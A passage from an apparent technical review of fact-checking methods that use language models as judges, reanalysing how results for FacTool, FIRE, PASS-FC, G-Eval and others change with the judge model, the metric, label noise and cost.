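|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Write queries, weigh snippets | 81.25 | 89.09 | +7.84 | 23 of 233 |
| Code | Write test inputs and trial solutions | 84.62 | 92.11 | +7.49 | 18 of 164 |
| Literature review | Compare author names | 91.80 | 95.24 | +3.44 | 2 of 186 |
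| Mathematics | Turn calculations into Python | 98.56 | 98.97 | +0.41 | 2 of 284 |

For mathematics, the model only has to translate a calculation into a line of Python, which then checks whether the two sides are equal. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could do the translation, so a better judge could improve little. With either model, FacTool caught the error in 23 × 4,319,216 = 99,305,768.

Python also limits what FacTool can detect. In one word problem, a shop sells every second glass at 60% of the full price, but ChatGPT's solution charged full price for all of them. FacTool on GPT-4 missed the mistake because it checked only the arithmetic, and the multiplication was correct. With either model, FacTool correctly judged 78% of whole solutions to the mathematics problems.

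For literature reviews, FacTool looks up each cited title on Google Scholar and checks that the title and year match exactly. The model decides only whether the cited authors appear in the list Google Scholar returns. GPT-4 improved just two verdicts, but F1 rose by 3.44 points because only 33 of the 186 citations were real, so each one had a large effect on the score.

Code is different because Python runs the programs, but the model supplies the expected outputs. FacTool has the model write three test inputs and three solutions of its own, runs all the solutions, and takes the most common output for each input as the right answer. The program under test passes if its outputs match.

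This check fails when the model's own solutions share the program's mistake. One problem is to count how many times the digit 7 appears in the numbers below *n* that are divisible by 11 or 13. ChatGPT's program counted the numbers that contain a 7, so it counted 77 once instead of twice. For *n* = 100, the right answer is 3 and the program returned 2. Two of GPT-3.5's three solutions also returned 2 and formed a majority, so FacTool accepted the program. All three of GPT-4's solutions returned 3, so FacTool detected the error.

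The judge effect therefore depends on how much of the decision the model still makes, so adding a tool may not reduce it. The effect was small where Python or a text match settled most cases, but about as large for code as for question answering. FacTool beat Self-Check with both judges on all three of these tasks, so the ranking changed only in question answering.

### How firm the reversal is

FacTool's win over Self-Check with GPT-4 as the judge is more secure than the GPT-3.5 result, because FacTool did better on both true and false claims. It accepted one more true claim and rejected 15 more false ones.

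With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the result is much closer. Self-Check got 176 verdicts right and FacTool 173, a difference of 1.3 percentage points in accuracy. FacTool caught 27 more false claims but wrongly rejected 30 more true ones. If catching a false claim is worth at least 12% more than accepting a true one, FacTool is the better method on GPT-3.5 as well.

A rerun might also erase a gap of three claims. Pavlíček and colleagues sent the same 293 requests to the same model twice, with settings meant to make its output deterministic, and 20 verdicts changed. Eleven of those changes turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one or the reverse. If each were equally likely to go either way, the number of correct verdicts would shift by three or more in about 55% of reruns. Their model was not GPT-3.5, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that three claims are too few to settle the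 order. A significance test would have to account for many claims coming from the same answer.

The labels also matter when the gap is this small. Chern and colleagues labelled the claims themselves, and they marked as false the claim that the digital artwork *Everydays: The First 5000 Days* sold for $69 million, because the price was $69.3 million. Another annotator could reasonably have marked it as true. A few such decisions could erase or double the difference in accuracy.

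The ranking also depends on the Self-Check prompt. With three worked examples, Self-Check scored 80.23 on GPT-3.5 and 86.61 on GPT-4, and FacTool beat it on both judges, by 1.02 and 2.48 points. Adding the examples lowered Self-Check's score by 4.65 points on GPT-3.5 and raised it by 1.62 on GPT-4. If the paper had included only this three-shot version, it would have shown no reversal between FacTool and Self-Check.

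#### Labelling every claim true

There is a more basic problem with the F1 scores. A judge that accepted every claim unread would score 86.3. On GPT-3.5, FacTool and both versions of Self-Check score lower than that. On GPT-4, FacTool and three-shot Self-Check score higher, but zero-shot Self-Check still scores lower. *Loki* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports this baseline beside a rerun of FacTool on GPT-4o, which scored only 0.78, while *EMULATE* (Hong, Luo and Wan, 2025) reports 0.87 with GPT-4.1.

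With GPT-3.5 as the judge, both methods thus do worse by this measure than not checking at all. Self-Check may have ranked higher largely because it came closer to accepting every claim. It accepted 200 of the 233 claims, and FacTool accepted 143.

The baseline also varies with the mix of claims, so *FaaF (2024)* advises against comparing F1 scores across sets with different shares of true claims. If a share *p* of the claims is true, accepting every claim gives a recall of 1 and a precision of *p*, so the baseline is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). Self-Check's 90.80 on the mathematics claims with GPT-3.5 is poor because it is below the baseline of 92.8. FacTool's 91.80 on the literature reviews is far above the baseline of 30.1.

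Recalculating the comparison with false-claim F1, on which this baseline scores zero, removes the reversal.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Judge effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Check | 36.0 | 53.1 | +17.1 |
| FacTool | 58.9 | 70.9 | +12.0 |
| Method effect | +22.9 | +17.8 | |

FacTool now beats Self-Check by a wide margin with both judges. Self-Check gains about 5 points more from GPT-4 than FacTool does, so the interaction has changed sign, to about −5 points. The verdicts are the same as in the first table, but the scores here measure how well a method catches false claims rather than how well it accepts true ones.

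Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured how well the judges detected errors. On their world-knowledge questions, with answers split into claims, adding reference documents raised GPT-3.5's F1 from 18.4 to 33.1 and GPT-4's from 39.2 to 50.4, a slightly larger gain for GPT-3.5. The documents came from links chosen by human annotators, so they were probably better evidence than FacTool's search snippets.

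#### Judging whole answers

For whole answers, the ranking depends on the metric as well as the judge. FacTool was more accurate with both judges, classifying 32 of the 50 answers correctly with GPT-3.5 and 39 with GPT-4. Self-Check classified 27 correctly with each, the same number one would get by calling every answer non-factual. But the ranking by F1 reverses between judges, as it does at the claim level, with Self-Check ahead by 2.27 points with GPT-3.5 and FacTool ahead by 6.12 with GPT-4.

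I would not put much weight on either measure here.

With 50 answers, each one is worth two percentage points of accuracy. The two methods may also have reached their verdicts on answers differently. Self-Check on GPT-4 rejected 57 claims but only six answers. If one rejected claim were enough to fail an answer, all 57 would have to come from those six, an average of 9.5 claims each, although the average answer contained fewer than five claims.

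#### Clearer reversals

Other changes of method are better evidence that a ranking can depend on the judge. When Chen and colleagues split text into claims before judging it, instead of judging each passage whole, the error-detection F1 across their full test set rose from 4.9 to 11.8 with GPT-3.5 but fell from 35.4 to 33.1 with GPT-4. Asking the judge to reason before answering had the opposite effect, lowering GPT-3.5's F1 from 4.9 to 3.8 and raising GPT-4's from 35.4 to 42.0.

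These reversals appear in a measure that gives a judge no credit for accepting everything, but GPT-3.5 scored so low that it was barely detecting errors. The second reversal disappeared when Chen and colleagues sampled several chains of reasoning from GPT-3.5 and combined the verdicts. Reasoning first was then clearly better than answering directly, as it already was on GPT-4.

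## Factcheck-Bench and FIRE: a mixed comparison and a rerun with matched judges

Chern and colleagues ran each method on each judge, so readers can see the ranking change with the judge. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) tested its own pipeline, Factcheck-GPT, only on GPT-4 and compared it with older methods on weaker judges. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) ran Factcheck-GPT and FacTool on the same judges and found that neither was consistently better.

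### GPT-4 for one method only

The Factcheck-Bench test set contains 661 checkable claims from 94 ChatGPT answers. Annotators labeled 159 of the claims false. With web evidence, GPT-3.5 reached an F1 of 0.46 on false claims and Inst-LLaMA reached 0.47. Perplexity.ai reached 0.53, and Factcheck-GPT reached 0.63.

The increase from 0.46 to 0.63 can't be attributed to the pipeline, because the judge, the prompt and the search procedure changed at the same time.

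Factcheck-GPT scored higher than GPT-3.5 on false claims but slightly lower on true ones, with an F1 of 0.79 compared with 0.81. Accepting every claim would have given an F1 of 0.88 on true claims. Factcheck-GPT caught 80% of the false claims, compared with 62% for GPT-3.5, but it also rejected slightly more of the true ones, 29% compared with 26%.

The published figures also suggest that the two scores come from different mixes of claims. Suppose a share *q* of the claims is false, and a judge rejects a share *r* of the false claims and a share *a* of the true ones. Its precision on false claims is then

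$$P = \frac{qr}{qr+(1-q)a}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{Pa}{(1-P)r}.$$

For GPT-3.5, *P* = 0.37, *a* = 0.26 and *r* = 0.62, which gives a share of false claims, *q*, of about 20%. The share is 19% for Inst-LLaMA and Perplexity.ai, but 28% for Factcheck-GPT, whose values are 0.52, 0.29 and 0.80. Rounding is too small to explain the difference, and the cause is unclear. The difference matters because false-claim F1 rises with *q*. If *q* were 20%, Factcheck-GPT's rates would give an F1 of about 0.54, so roughly half of its lead over GPT-3.5 may come from its higher share of false claims.

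*OpenFactCheck* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to two more sets of claims. FacTool-QA contains the 233 claims from Chern and colleagues, and FELM-WK is the world-knowledge part of FELM. The table gives F1 scores for false claims.

| Method and judge | Factcheck-Bench | FacTool-QA | FELM-WK |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, LLaMA | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| FActScore, GPT-3.5 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
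| FacTool, LLaMA | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| FacTool, GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Perplexity.ai | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Factcheck-GPT, GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Rejecting every claim | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

Wang, Wang and colleagues identify the GPT-4 judge as gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 and attribute Factcheck-GPT's lead to the stronger model and the prompts. But FacTool had already scored 0.71 on the FacTool-QA claims with the March 2023 version of GPT-4, higher than Factcheck-GPT's 0.63. This makes Factcheck-GPT's lead look doubtful, though it doesn't establish that FacTool is better, because the GPT-4 versions and the search results differ.

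The first four rows do form a matched-judge comparison. FacTool beats FActScore in all six pairings, by 0.04 to 0.13, while replacing LLaMA with GPT-3.5 changes a score by more than 0.01 only once. FacTool searched the web and FActScore used Wikipedia, so the source of the evidence probably mattered more here than the choice between two fairly weak judges. (Which LLaMA model this was is uncertain. *OpenFactCheck* calls it LLaMA 3 8B, but *Factcheck-Bench* gives identical scores for Inst-LLaMA.)

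### Four methods on two judges

Xie and colleagues compared FacTool, Factcheck-GPT, SAFE (another search-based method) and their own method, FIRE, on GPT-4o and the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini. In FIRE, the judge either gives a verdict or writes a search query. After each search it does the same with the new evidence, until it is confident or reaches a limit, so the judge also determines how much evidence is collected.

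The test claims came from FacTool-QA, FELM-WK (184 claims) and BingCheck (142 claims), a set of claims from a search-assisted chatbot. These are the F1 scores for false claims.

| Method | FacTool-QA, GPT-4o | FacTool-QA, mini | FELM-WK, GPT-4o | FELM-WK, mini | BingCheck, GPT-4o | BingCheck, mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Factcheck-GPT | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
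| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| FIRE | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

On FacTool-QA, Factcheck-GPT led FacTool by 0.10 in the mixed comparison. When GPT-4o judged for both, it led by only 0.02, and with GPT-4o-mini it trailed by 0.07. Most of the original lead probably came from GPT-4. With either matched judge, Factcheck-GPT trailed FacTool on FELM-WK and led on BingCheck.

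On FacTool-QA and BingCheck, the order of the four methods is similar with both judges, and only one pair swaps places in each. On FELM-WK, SAFE falls from first to last when GPT-4o-mini replaces GPT-4o. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Four methods form six pairs. FacTool is ahead of both FIRE and Factcheck-GPT with either judge, but the other four pairs change order, so

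$$\tau=\frac{2-4}{6}=-0.33.$$

### How much the reversal on FELM-WK means

With only four methods, a tau of −0.33 is quite weak evidence, because a random second ranking would give a tau this low or lower 37.5% of the time (9 of the 24 possible orders).

The scores behind the first ranking are also very close. With GPT-4o, all four methods score between 0.61 and 0.65, and a single false claim changes SAFE's score by about 0.01, which is its entire lead over FacTool. SAFE's drop with GPT-4o-mini is larger, since it caught about 51 of the 85 false claims with GPT-4o and about 37 with GPT-4o-mini.

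False-claim F1 is also a poor basis for ranking methods on this set. A method that rejects every claim scores 2*q*/(1 + *q*), where *q* is the share of false claims. That share is unusually high here, at 85 of 184, so rejecting everything would score 0.63, as much as FIRE on GPT-4o and more than any method on GPT-4o-mini. (Xie and colleagues list 0.44 for this baseline, which fits a longer version of FELM-WK with 532 claims.) FacTool leads on GPT-4o-mini largely because it rejects so many claims. By the published rates, it caught about 66 false claims but also rejected about 62 of the 99 true ones.

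The reversal nearly disappears if we rank the methods by accuracy, which can be calculated from the same published rates.

| Method | Accuracy on FELM-WK, GPT-4o | Accuracy on FELM-WK, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| FIRE | 71% | 64% |
| SAFE | 71% | 61% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 65% | 56% |
| FacTool | 62% | 56% |

FIRE and SAFE are now the top two methods with both judges. GPT-4o also raises every method's score by six to ten points, so on this set the judge's effect on scores is much clearer than its effect on the ranking.

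Many of the labels are doubtful too. Xie and colleagues examined 135 claims that their system got wrong. Of the 66 from FELM-WK, half were problems with the dataset: twelve were not claims (one was the name "Elvis Presley"), eleven were unclear or subjective, and ten appeared to have the wrong label. Only eight of the 45 errors on FacTool-QA were of these kinds. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* found a similar problem in other test sets. Two language models reviewed 40 errors, and each classed 38% as labelling mistakes or debatable cases. The study treats accuracy gaps below about five points as possible label noise.

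On BingCheck, three of the four methods scored higher with the smaller judge. The evidence is again weak because the set has only 42 false claims. FIRE caught about 28 of them with either judge, and its score rose from 0.68 to 0.70 because it wrongly rejected two or three fewer true claims with GPT-4o-mini. Factcheck-GPT's gain of 0.08 is more substantial, since it wrongly rejected about eight fewer true claims and caught about two more false ones.

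The mix of claims in BingCheck is also artificial. The original data had 3,581 true claims and 42 false ones, and Xie and colleagues kept all the false claims but only a sample of 100 true ones. If FIRE on GPT-4o rejected 12% of all 3,581 true claims, as it did of the sample, it would make about 430 wrong rejections and only 28 correct ones, and its false-claim F1 would fall to about 0.11. The scores on this set are therefore useful for comparing judges, but are a poor guide to how reliable a rejection would be in practice.

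### What a more expensive judge buys

Before comparing methods, Xie and colleagues tested nine judges in FIRE on 631 Factcheck-Bench claims. All nine used the same method, so the differences in their results reflect the judge and the searches it made.

| Judge | Model cost | Search cost | True-claim F1 | False-claim F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | $145.66 | $0.80 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $13.21 | $1.63 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
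| GPT-4o-mini | $0.19 | $0.44 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Claude 3 Opus | $48.64 | $1.43 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | $10.45 | $1.47 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | $0.56 | $0.85 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| o1-mini | $20.06 | $1.13 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | $3.95 | $2.27 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Mistral 7B | $1.84 | $1.22 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, cost 766 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, or 232 times as much including searches. It got about eleven more verdicts right for the extra $146. Xie and colleagues concluded that fact-checking may not need the most advanced models and that GPT-4o-mini is good enough for large-scale use.

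Later results from Xie and colleagues support this less well. On FacTool-QA and FELM-WK, FIRE's F1 on false claims was 0.09 and 0.10 higher with GPT-4o than with GPT-4o-mini. The nine-judge test also used the claims on which they had tuned FIRE, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. A cheap judge can therefore look equivalent to an expensive one on one set of claims and do clearly worse on another.

Judges with similar F1 scores can also make different errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 85% of the false claims and GPT-4o-mini caught 74%, a difference of about 17 claims. But Sonnet also rejected about 24 more true claims, so their F1 scores are only 0.02 apart. Someone screening medical advice might pay for Sonnet to catch more false claims, while someone estimating a chatbot's factual precision might prefer GPT-4o-mini because it rejects fewer true ones.

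The cost of fact-checking depends on searches as well as the judge model. Checking all 559 claims in the three test sets cost $3.95 with FIRE on GPT-4o, including searches. FacTool on the cheaper GPT-4o-mini cost $5.16 because it searched much more, and its false-claim F1 was lower on all three sets. When Wang, Wang and colleagues checked 765 claims, Factcheck-GPT on GPT-4 cost $25.20 more than FacTool on GPT-3.5, and $10.80 of the difference was for searches from a more expensive supplier.

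Matched-judge comparisons were inexpensive by this point. Testing all eight combinations of method and judge on the 559 claims cost about $73, not counting Factcheck-GPT's own web scraping.

### PASS-FC: some matched judges and some mixed ones

*PASS-FC* (Zhuang, 2025) introduces a method that adds dates and descriptions of people and places to each claim, then searches trusted sites and, if necessary, searches in other languages. The main results are macro-F1 scores (the mean of F1 on true claims and F1 on false claims), averaged over five test sets. PASS-FC on GPT-4o scores 77.7 and FacTool on GPT-3.5 scores 64.0, a difference of 13.7 points. When both run on GPT-3.5, PASS-FC leads by only 3.0 points, so the other 10.7 come from changing its judge to GPT-4o.

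PASS-FC scores higher on average than FIRE when both use the same judge, by 1.2 points with GPT-4o and 1.9 with GPT-4o-mini. Switching the judge from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o has a larger effect and raises the average by 4.4 points for FIRE and 3.7 for PASS-FC.

The ranking of FIRE and PASS-FC reverses between judges on SciFact-Open, a set of 191 scientific claims, though the averages don't show it. With GPT-4o, FIRE is more accurate, at 87.4% compared with 82.2% for PASS-FC. With GPT-4o-mini, PASS-FC leads by 85.9% to 79.1%. These gaps amount to about ten and thirteen claims, so this reversal is harder to dismiss than the one on FELM-WK. Scoring may explain part of it, because PASS-FC can call a claim inconclusive, which always counts as an error in accuracy when every claim is labelled true or false. By macro-F1, FIRE's lead with GPT-4o is only 1.7 points.

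The Factcheck-GPT row in the PASS-FC results mixes two judges. Zhuang copied the scores on three test sets from earlier work that used GPT-4 Turbo, then ran the other two test sets with GPT-4o-mini to save money. Factcheck-GPT's average of 65.9 therefore combines scores from both judges. The copied FELM-WK scores for FIRE have a different problem, because they come from the 184 unsplit claims, while PASS-FC judged a larger set of split claims.

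Some methods depend on the judge far more than others. On AVeriTeC, DEFAME, a system designed to check images as well as text, was 74.0% accurate with GPT-4o and 59.2% with GPT-4o-mini, a drop of 14.8 points. PASS-FC dropped only 1.8 points, from 72.0% to 70.2%. Comparing the two methods' scores directly is risky because DEFAME drew on a prepared collection of evidence and PASS-FC on Google, but it is fair to compare the drops to see how much each method relies on its judge.

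By this time, GPT-4o-mini was cheaper than GPT-3.5. On two of the test sets, PASS-FC cost $0.19 with GPT-4o-mini and $0.58 with GPT-3.5, and its average macro-F1 was seven points higher with GPT-4o-mini.

### Judges from 2025 and 2026

FIRE relies on the judge's stated confidence, which is a problem if the judge is overconfident. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) replaces this with two measurements. One is how strongly the model's probabilities favor "true" or "false". The other is whether its explanations agree when it has to assume first that the claim is true and then that it is false. The method, PCC, answers from memory only if both measurements are high, and otherwise searches. The table shows false-claim F1 on FELM-WK.

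| Judge | FIRE | PCC | Method effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.23 | 0.66 | +0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.52 | 0.55 | +0.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 | 0.60 | +0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.68 | +0.05 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.65 | 0.68 | +0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.72 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.71 | 0.74 | +0.03 |

PCC is ahead with every judge, but by 0.43 with GPT-3.5 and by only 0.02 or 0.03 with the newest ones. On GPT-3.5, FIRE's true-claim F1 was 0.70, the same as for accepting every claim on this set, so the judge was probably accepting almost everything. A paper that tested PCC only on GPT-3.5 would have made it look like a huge advance. With a 2025 judge, the same comparison gives a gain smaller than the likely label noise in FELM-WK. (The FIRE scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini match those of Xie and colleagues exactly, so they may be copies rather than new runs.)

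With FIRE, the Gemini results also support using a cheaper judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheaper model, was within 0.01 of Gemini 2.5 Pro on FELM-WK and on HoVER, a set of claims that require several pieces of evidence, and 0.04 ahead on the scientific claims of SciFact. With PCC, Pro was better on all three, by 0.02 to 0.05. This changed the order of the methods on HoVER, where PCC was 0.03 ahead of FIRE with Pro but 0.03 behind it with Flash.

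A larger judge can even do worse than a smaller one. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave several open models the same evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims, with no searching. They compared a single judge with a "Tribunal", in which the model argues for and against the claim in separate calls and then checks the quotations it used.

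| Correct verdicts of 300 | Qwen 3.5 9B | Qwen 3.5 27B | Judge effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 186 | 156 | −30 |
| Tribunal | 164 | 156 | −8 |
| Method effect | −22 | 0 | |

Comparing the methods on different judge models can make either one look better here. The Tribunal on the 9B model beats the single 27B judge by 8 claims, but the Tribunal on the 27B model loses to the single 9B judge by 30. When both methods use the same model, the Tribunal is 22 claims worse than the single judge on 9B and level with it on 27B.

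The 27B judge scored lower than the 9B judge mainly because it answered "not enough information" too often. It gave that answer on 151 claims and the 9B judge did so on 93, although only 45 claims had that label. When the 27B judge did decide, it was right slightly more often, 81% of the time compared with 75%. The gap in their scores therefore depends on the mix of claims. On claims labelled supported or refuted, the 9B judge was right 70% of the time and the 27B judge 56%. On claims labelled as lacking evidence, the 9B judge was right 73% of the time and the 27B judge 84%. Leaving aside claims with conflicting evidence, the 27B judge would score higher if more than about 55% of the claims lacked enough evidence.

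*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* found that the effect of evidence can depend more on the claims than on the judge. It tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B with and without retrieved passages on four test sets. The passages raised both judges' accuracy on AVeriTeC, by 21.6 and 6.8 points, and lowered it on the social-media posts of ClimateCheck, by 24.4 and 19.4 points. On each of the other two sets, the passages also moved both judges' accuracy in the same direction. But the ranking of the judges changed on ClimateFEVER, a set of climate claims. Without passages, the 8B model was ahead by 39.0% to 24.0%, because the 70B model labeled most of the claims as refuted. With passages, the 70B model was slightly ahead.

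The same study tested FIRE's central idea by letting Claude Opus 4.8 ask for a second search. On AVeriTeC, this raised its accuracy from 38.1% to 47.6%, a gain of six correct verdicts. On 55 ClimateCheck claims, it lowered accuracy from 60.0% to 56.4%, a loss of two. Both results were well below the judge's accuracy with evidence chosen by human annotators, which was 70.9% on ClimateCheck. With a judge this strong, better evidence could improve the results far more than a second search through the same collection.

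## Checking summaries: where GPT-4 beats GPT-3.5 and where it does not

A judge that checks a summary does not have to search for evidence. It receives the source text and decides whether the summary is faithful, meaning that the source supports everything in it. Stored knowledge also matters less, because a true statement still counts as an error if the source doesn't contain it. A difference between two judges on this task therefore mostly reflects how well they read and reason. (FACTS Grounding sets a similar task with long documents and several judges.)

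Summaries can be difficult to check. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of an interview about airline delays. The summary says that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the interview, the expert accepts the point about weather and disputes only the one about labour. To catch the error, a judge has to treat "but experts disagree" as two claims, of which the one about weather is wrong.

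### Correlations near zero

In 2023, Fu and colleagues found almost no agreement between language models and people on this task. They used FRANK, a collection of news summaries by nine older summarisation models, in which human annotators had marked specific types of error. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 each judged the summaries using both the question-answering procedure and the direct rating from 1 to 5.

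Fu and colleagues measured agreement with partial correlations, which remove differences between the summarisation systems and between the two news datasets in FRANK. Without this step, a judge could do well by giving low ratings to everything from a weak system. The table shows some results for direct rating. Pearson correlations use the values themselves, and Spearman correlations use only their rank order.

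| Human label | GPT-3.5, Pearson | GPT-3.5, Spearman | GPT-4, Pearson | GPT-4, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall factuality | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Predicate errors (wrong action or relation) | 0.02 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Circumstance errors (such as a wrong time or place) | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Coreference errors (such as a wrong pronoun) | 0.02 | −0.27 | −0.03 | −0.02 |

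PaLM-2's correlations for direct rating were all slightly negative. With the question-answering procedure, every judge's correlations were between -0.15 and 0.15. The only two values above 0.3 in the study were GPT-3.5's Spearman correlations for predicate and circumstance errors.

Those two values are weak evidence that GPT-3.5 was good at spotting such errors. The matching Pearson correlations are close to zero, and the same ratings have a Spearman correlation of −0.27 with the coreference labels. Fu and colleagues found the negative values worrying.

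The statistical method might have produced this pattern. Suppose a judge gives nearly every summary a 5, and its average rating is 4.9 for system A and 4.7 for system B. One way to remove the difference between systems is to subtract each system's average, which leaves a summary rated 5 at +0.1 for A and +0.3 for B. Ranking these values puts every B summary rated 5 above every A summary rated 5, so the difference between systems returns. The same would happen with labels for rare errors. If Fu and colleagues ranked the values after such a subtraction, large Spearman correlations could appear in either direction even if the judge had detected nothing.

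Labels for single error types also limit how high a correlation can be. If half of all summaries were unfaithful and 10% contained a predicate error, the verdicts of a perfect judge of faithfulness would have a correlation of only 0.33 with the predicate labels, because the judge would also reject summaries with other errors.

This limit does not apply to the overall factuality label, where GPT-4 still reached only 0.09. The rating scale may partly explain that result. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) reports that models asked for a rating usually return whole numbers, and that one number often dominates, which leaves many ties. Fu and colleagues' prompt asked for a rating without any explanation, and its only worked example was a faithful summary rated 5.

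Later results on FRANK suggest that the near-zero correlations reflect this set-up more than the abilities of language models in general. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful texts that a judge accepts and the share of unfaithful texts that it rejects. Guessing or accepting everything scores 50%. GPT-4o scored 74.4% and GPT-5 76.5%. If half the summaries were faithful and a judge was equally accurate on both halves, 74.4% would correspond to a plain correlation of about 0.49. Some of that correlation could come from telling the two news datasets apart, which a partial correlation would remove, and GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models cannot do the task.

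### The same prompt on both judges

Three other studies from 2023 and 2024 ran one prompt on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 was the better judge of summaries in all of them.

Liu and colleagues' method, G-Eval, gives the judge a set of criteria and a list of steps that the model has written for itself. To get finer scores than whole numbers, it weights each possible rating *s* by the probability *p* that the model assigns to it:

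$$\text{score}=\sum_i p(s_i)\,s_i .$$

Each score is an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, so a judge that puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5 gives a score of 4.4. The GPT-3.5 model was text-davinci-003, not the Turbo version behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's probabilities were not available, so Liu and colleagues estimated them from 20 sampled ratings. They compared the scores with human scores on two sets of news summaries, SummEval and QAGS.

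Laban, Kryściński and colleagues built the SummEdits benchmark in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023). Annotators checked a small number of summaries, GPT-3.5 made small changes to them, and the annotators then decided whether each edited version was still faithful. The benchmark has 6,348 summaries of ten kinds of text, including news, legal bills and scenes from Shakespeare. Laban and colleagues also tested the judges on two older benchmarks, AggreFact for news and DialSummEval for dialogue.

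Tang and colleagues pooled ten human-labeled datasets into LLM-AggreFact, which had about 13,000 test claims. Four of the ten contain summaries, and most of the others contain answers from chatbots and search engines. The judges were the January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo.

The last column of the table gives the best small checker in each comparison. Small checkers are models trained for this kind of task that run without GPT. The first two rows show Spearman correlations, and the rest show balanced accuracy in percent.

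| Benchmark | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Judge effect | Best small checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, consistency | 0.386 | 0.507 | +0.121 | 0.446 (UniEval) |
| QAGS | 0.461 | 0.611 | +0.150 | 0.575 (UniEval) |
| SummEdits | 71.3 | 82.4 | +11.1 | 65.7 (QAFactEval) |
| AggreFact | 70.2 | 73.6 | +3.4 | 76.0 (DAE) |
| DialSummEval | 62.0 | 68.4 | +6.4 | 64.4 (QAFactEval) |
| LLM-AggreFact | 69.6 | 75.3 | +5.7 | 74.7 (MiniCheck-FT5) |

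GPT-4's lead is more than three times as large on SummEdits as on AggreFact. Faulty labels in AggreFact may explain part of the difference. Laban and colleagues examined 101 AggreFact summaries that were labelled faithful but that GPT-4 had rejected, and found that GPT-4 had identified a real error in 80 of them. These 80 count as mistakes by GPT-4, so AggreFact may understate its lead, unless GPT-3.5 caught the same errors. The SummEdits labels are more reliable, because the annotators only had to judge small edits and Laban and colleagues dropped the borderline cases.

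A different weakness of SummEdits is that a model was asked to insert the errors. Tang and colleagues left it out of LLM-AggreFact because they wanted errors that models make on their own. On the three benchmarks with such errors and the same metric, GPT-4 led by 3.4 to 6.4 points, which is probably the better guide to ordinary summaries.

Within SummEdits, GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 ranged from 6.8 points on scientific abstracts to 16.5 on Shakespeare. The lead was also larger when errors were harder to find, at 12.5 points on unfaithful summaries with one type of edit and 7.7 on those with four. When Laban and colleagues also showed GPT-4 the original, correct summary, its score rose from 82.4% to 88.9%, close to the 90.9% they estimated for people. Most of the difficulty was therefore in matching the summary to the source.

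#### A mixed comparison inside G-Eval

The G-Eval results also compare methods that used different judge models. On consistency, SummEval's measure of faithfulness, G-Eval scored 0.507 with GPT-4, and GPTScore, an older method, scored 0.449 with text-davinci-003. GPTScore rates a text by the probability the model assigns to it. With text-davinci-003, G-Eval scored only 0.386, which is 0.063 below GPTScore, so its published lead on consistency depends entirely on GPT-4. On the other three qualities that SummEval measures, G-Eval led when both methods used text-davinci-003, but by 0.021 at most.

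The prompt affected scores nearly as much as the choice of judge did. Removing the description from G-Eval's prompt lowered GPT-4's consistency score by 0.086, to 0.421, which is below the score of the trained checker UniEval. Removing the evaluation steps lowered it by 0.014, and removing the probability weighting by 0.006.

### Where GPT-3.5 did better

Liu and colleagues found one exception to GPT-4's lead on a related task, scoring dialogue replies from Topical-Chat for groundedness, or how well a reply uses the facts supplied. GPT-3.5's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.586 with the human scores, compared with 0.531 for GPT-4's. The Spearman correlations were closer, at 0.567 and 0.551. The two judges had similar results across all four qualities, and Liu and colleagues concluded from this that the benchmark was fairly easy for G-Eval.

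Laban and colleagues found larger reversals when they changed the prompt. They used 150 news examples from FactCC, 125 of which contained a planted error, and averaged balanced accuracy over several prompts of each type.

| Type of prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Judge effect |
|---|---|---|---|
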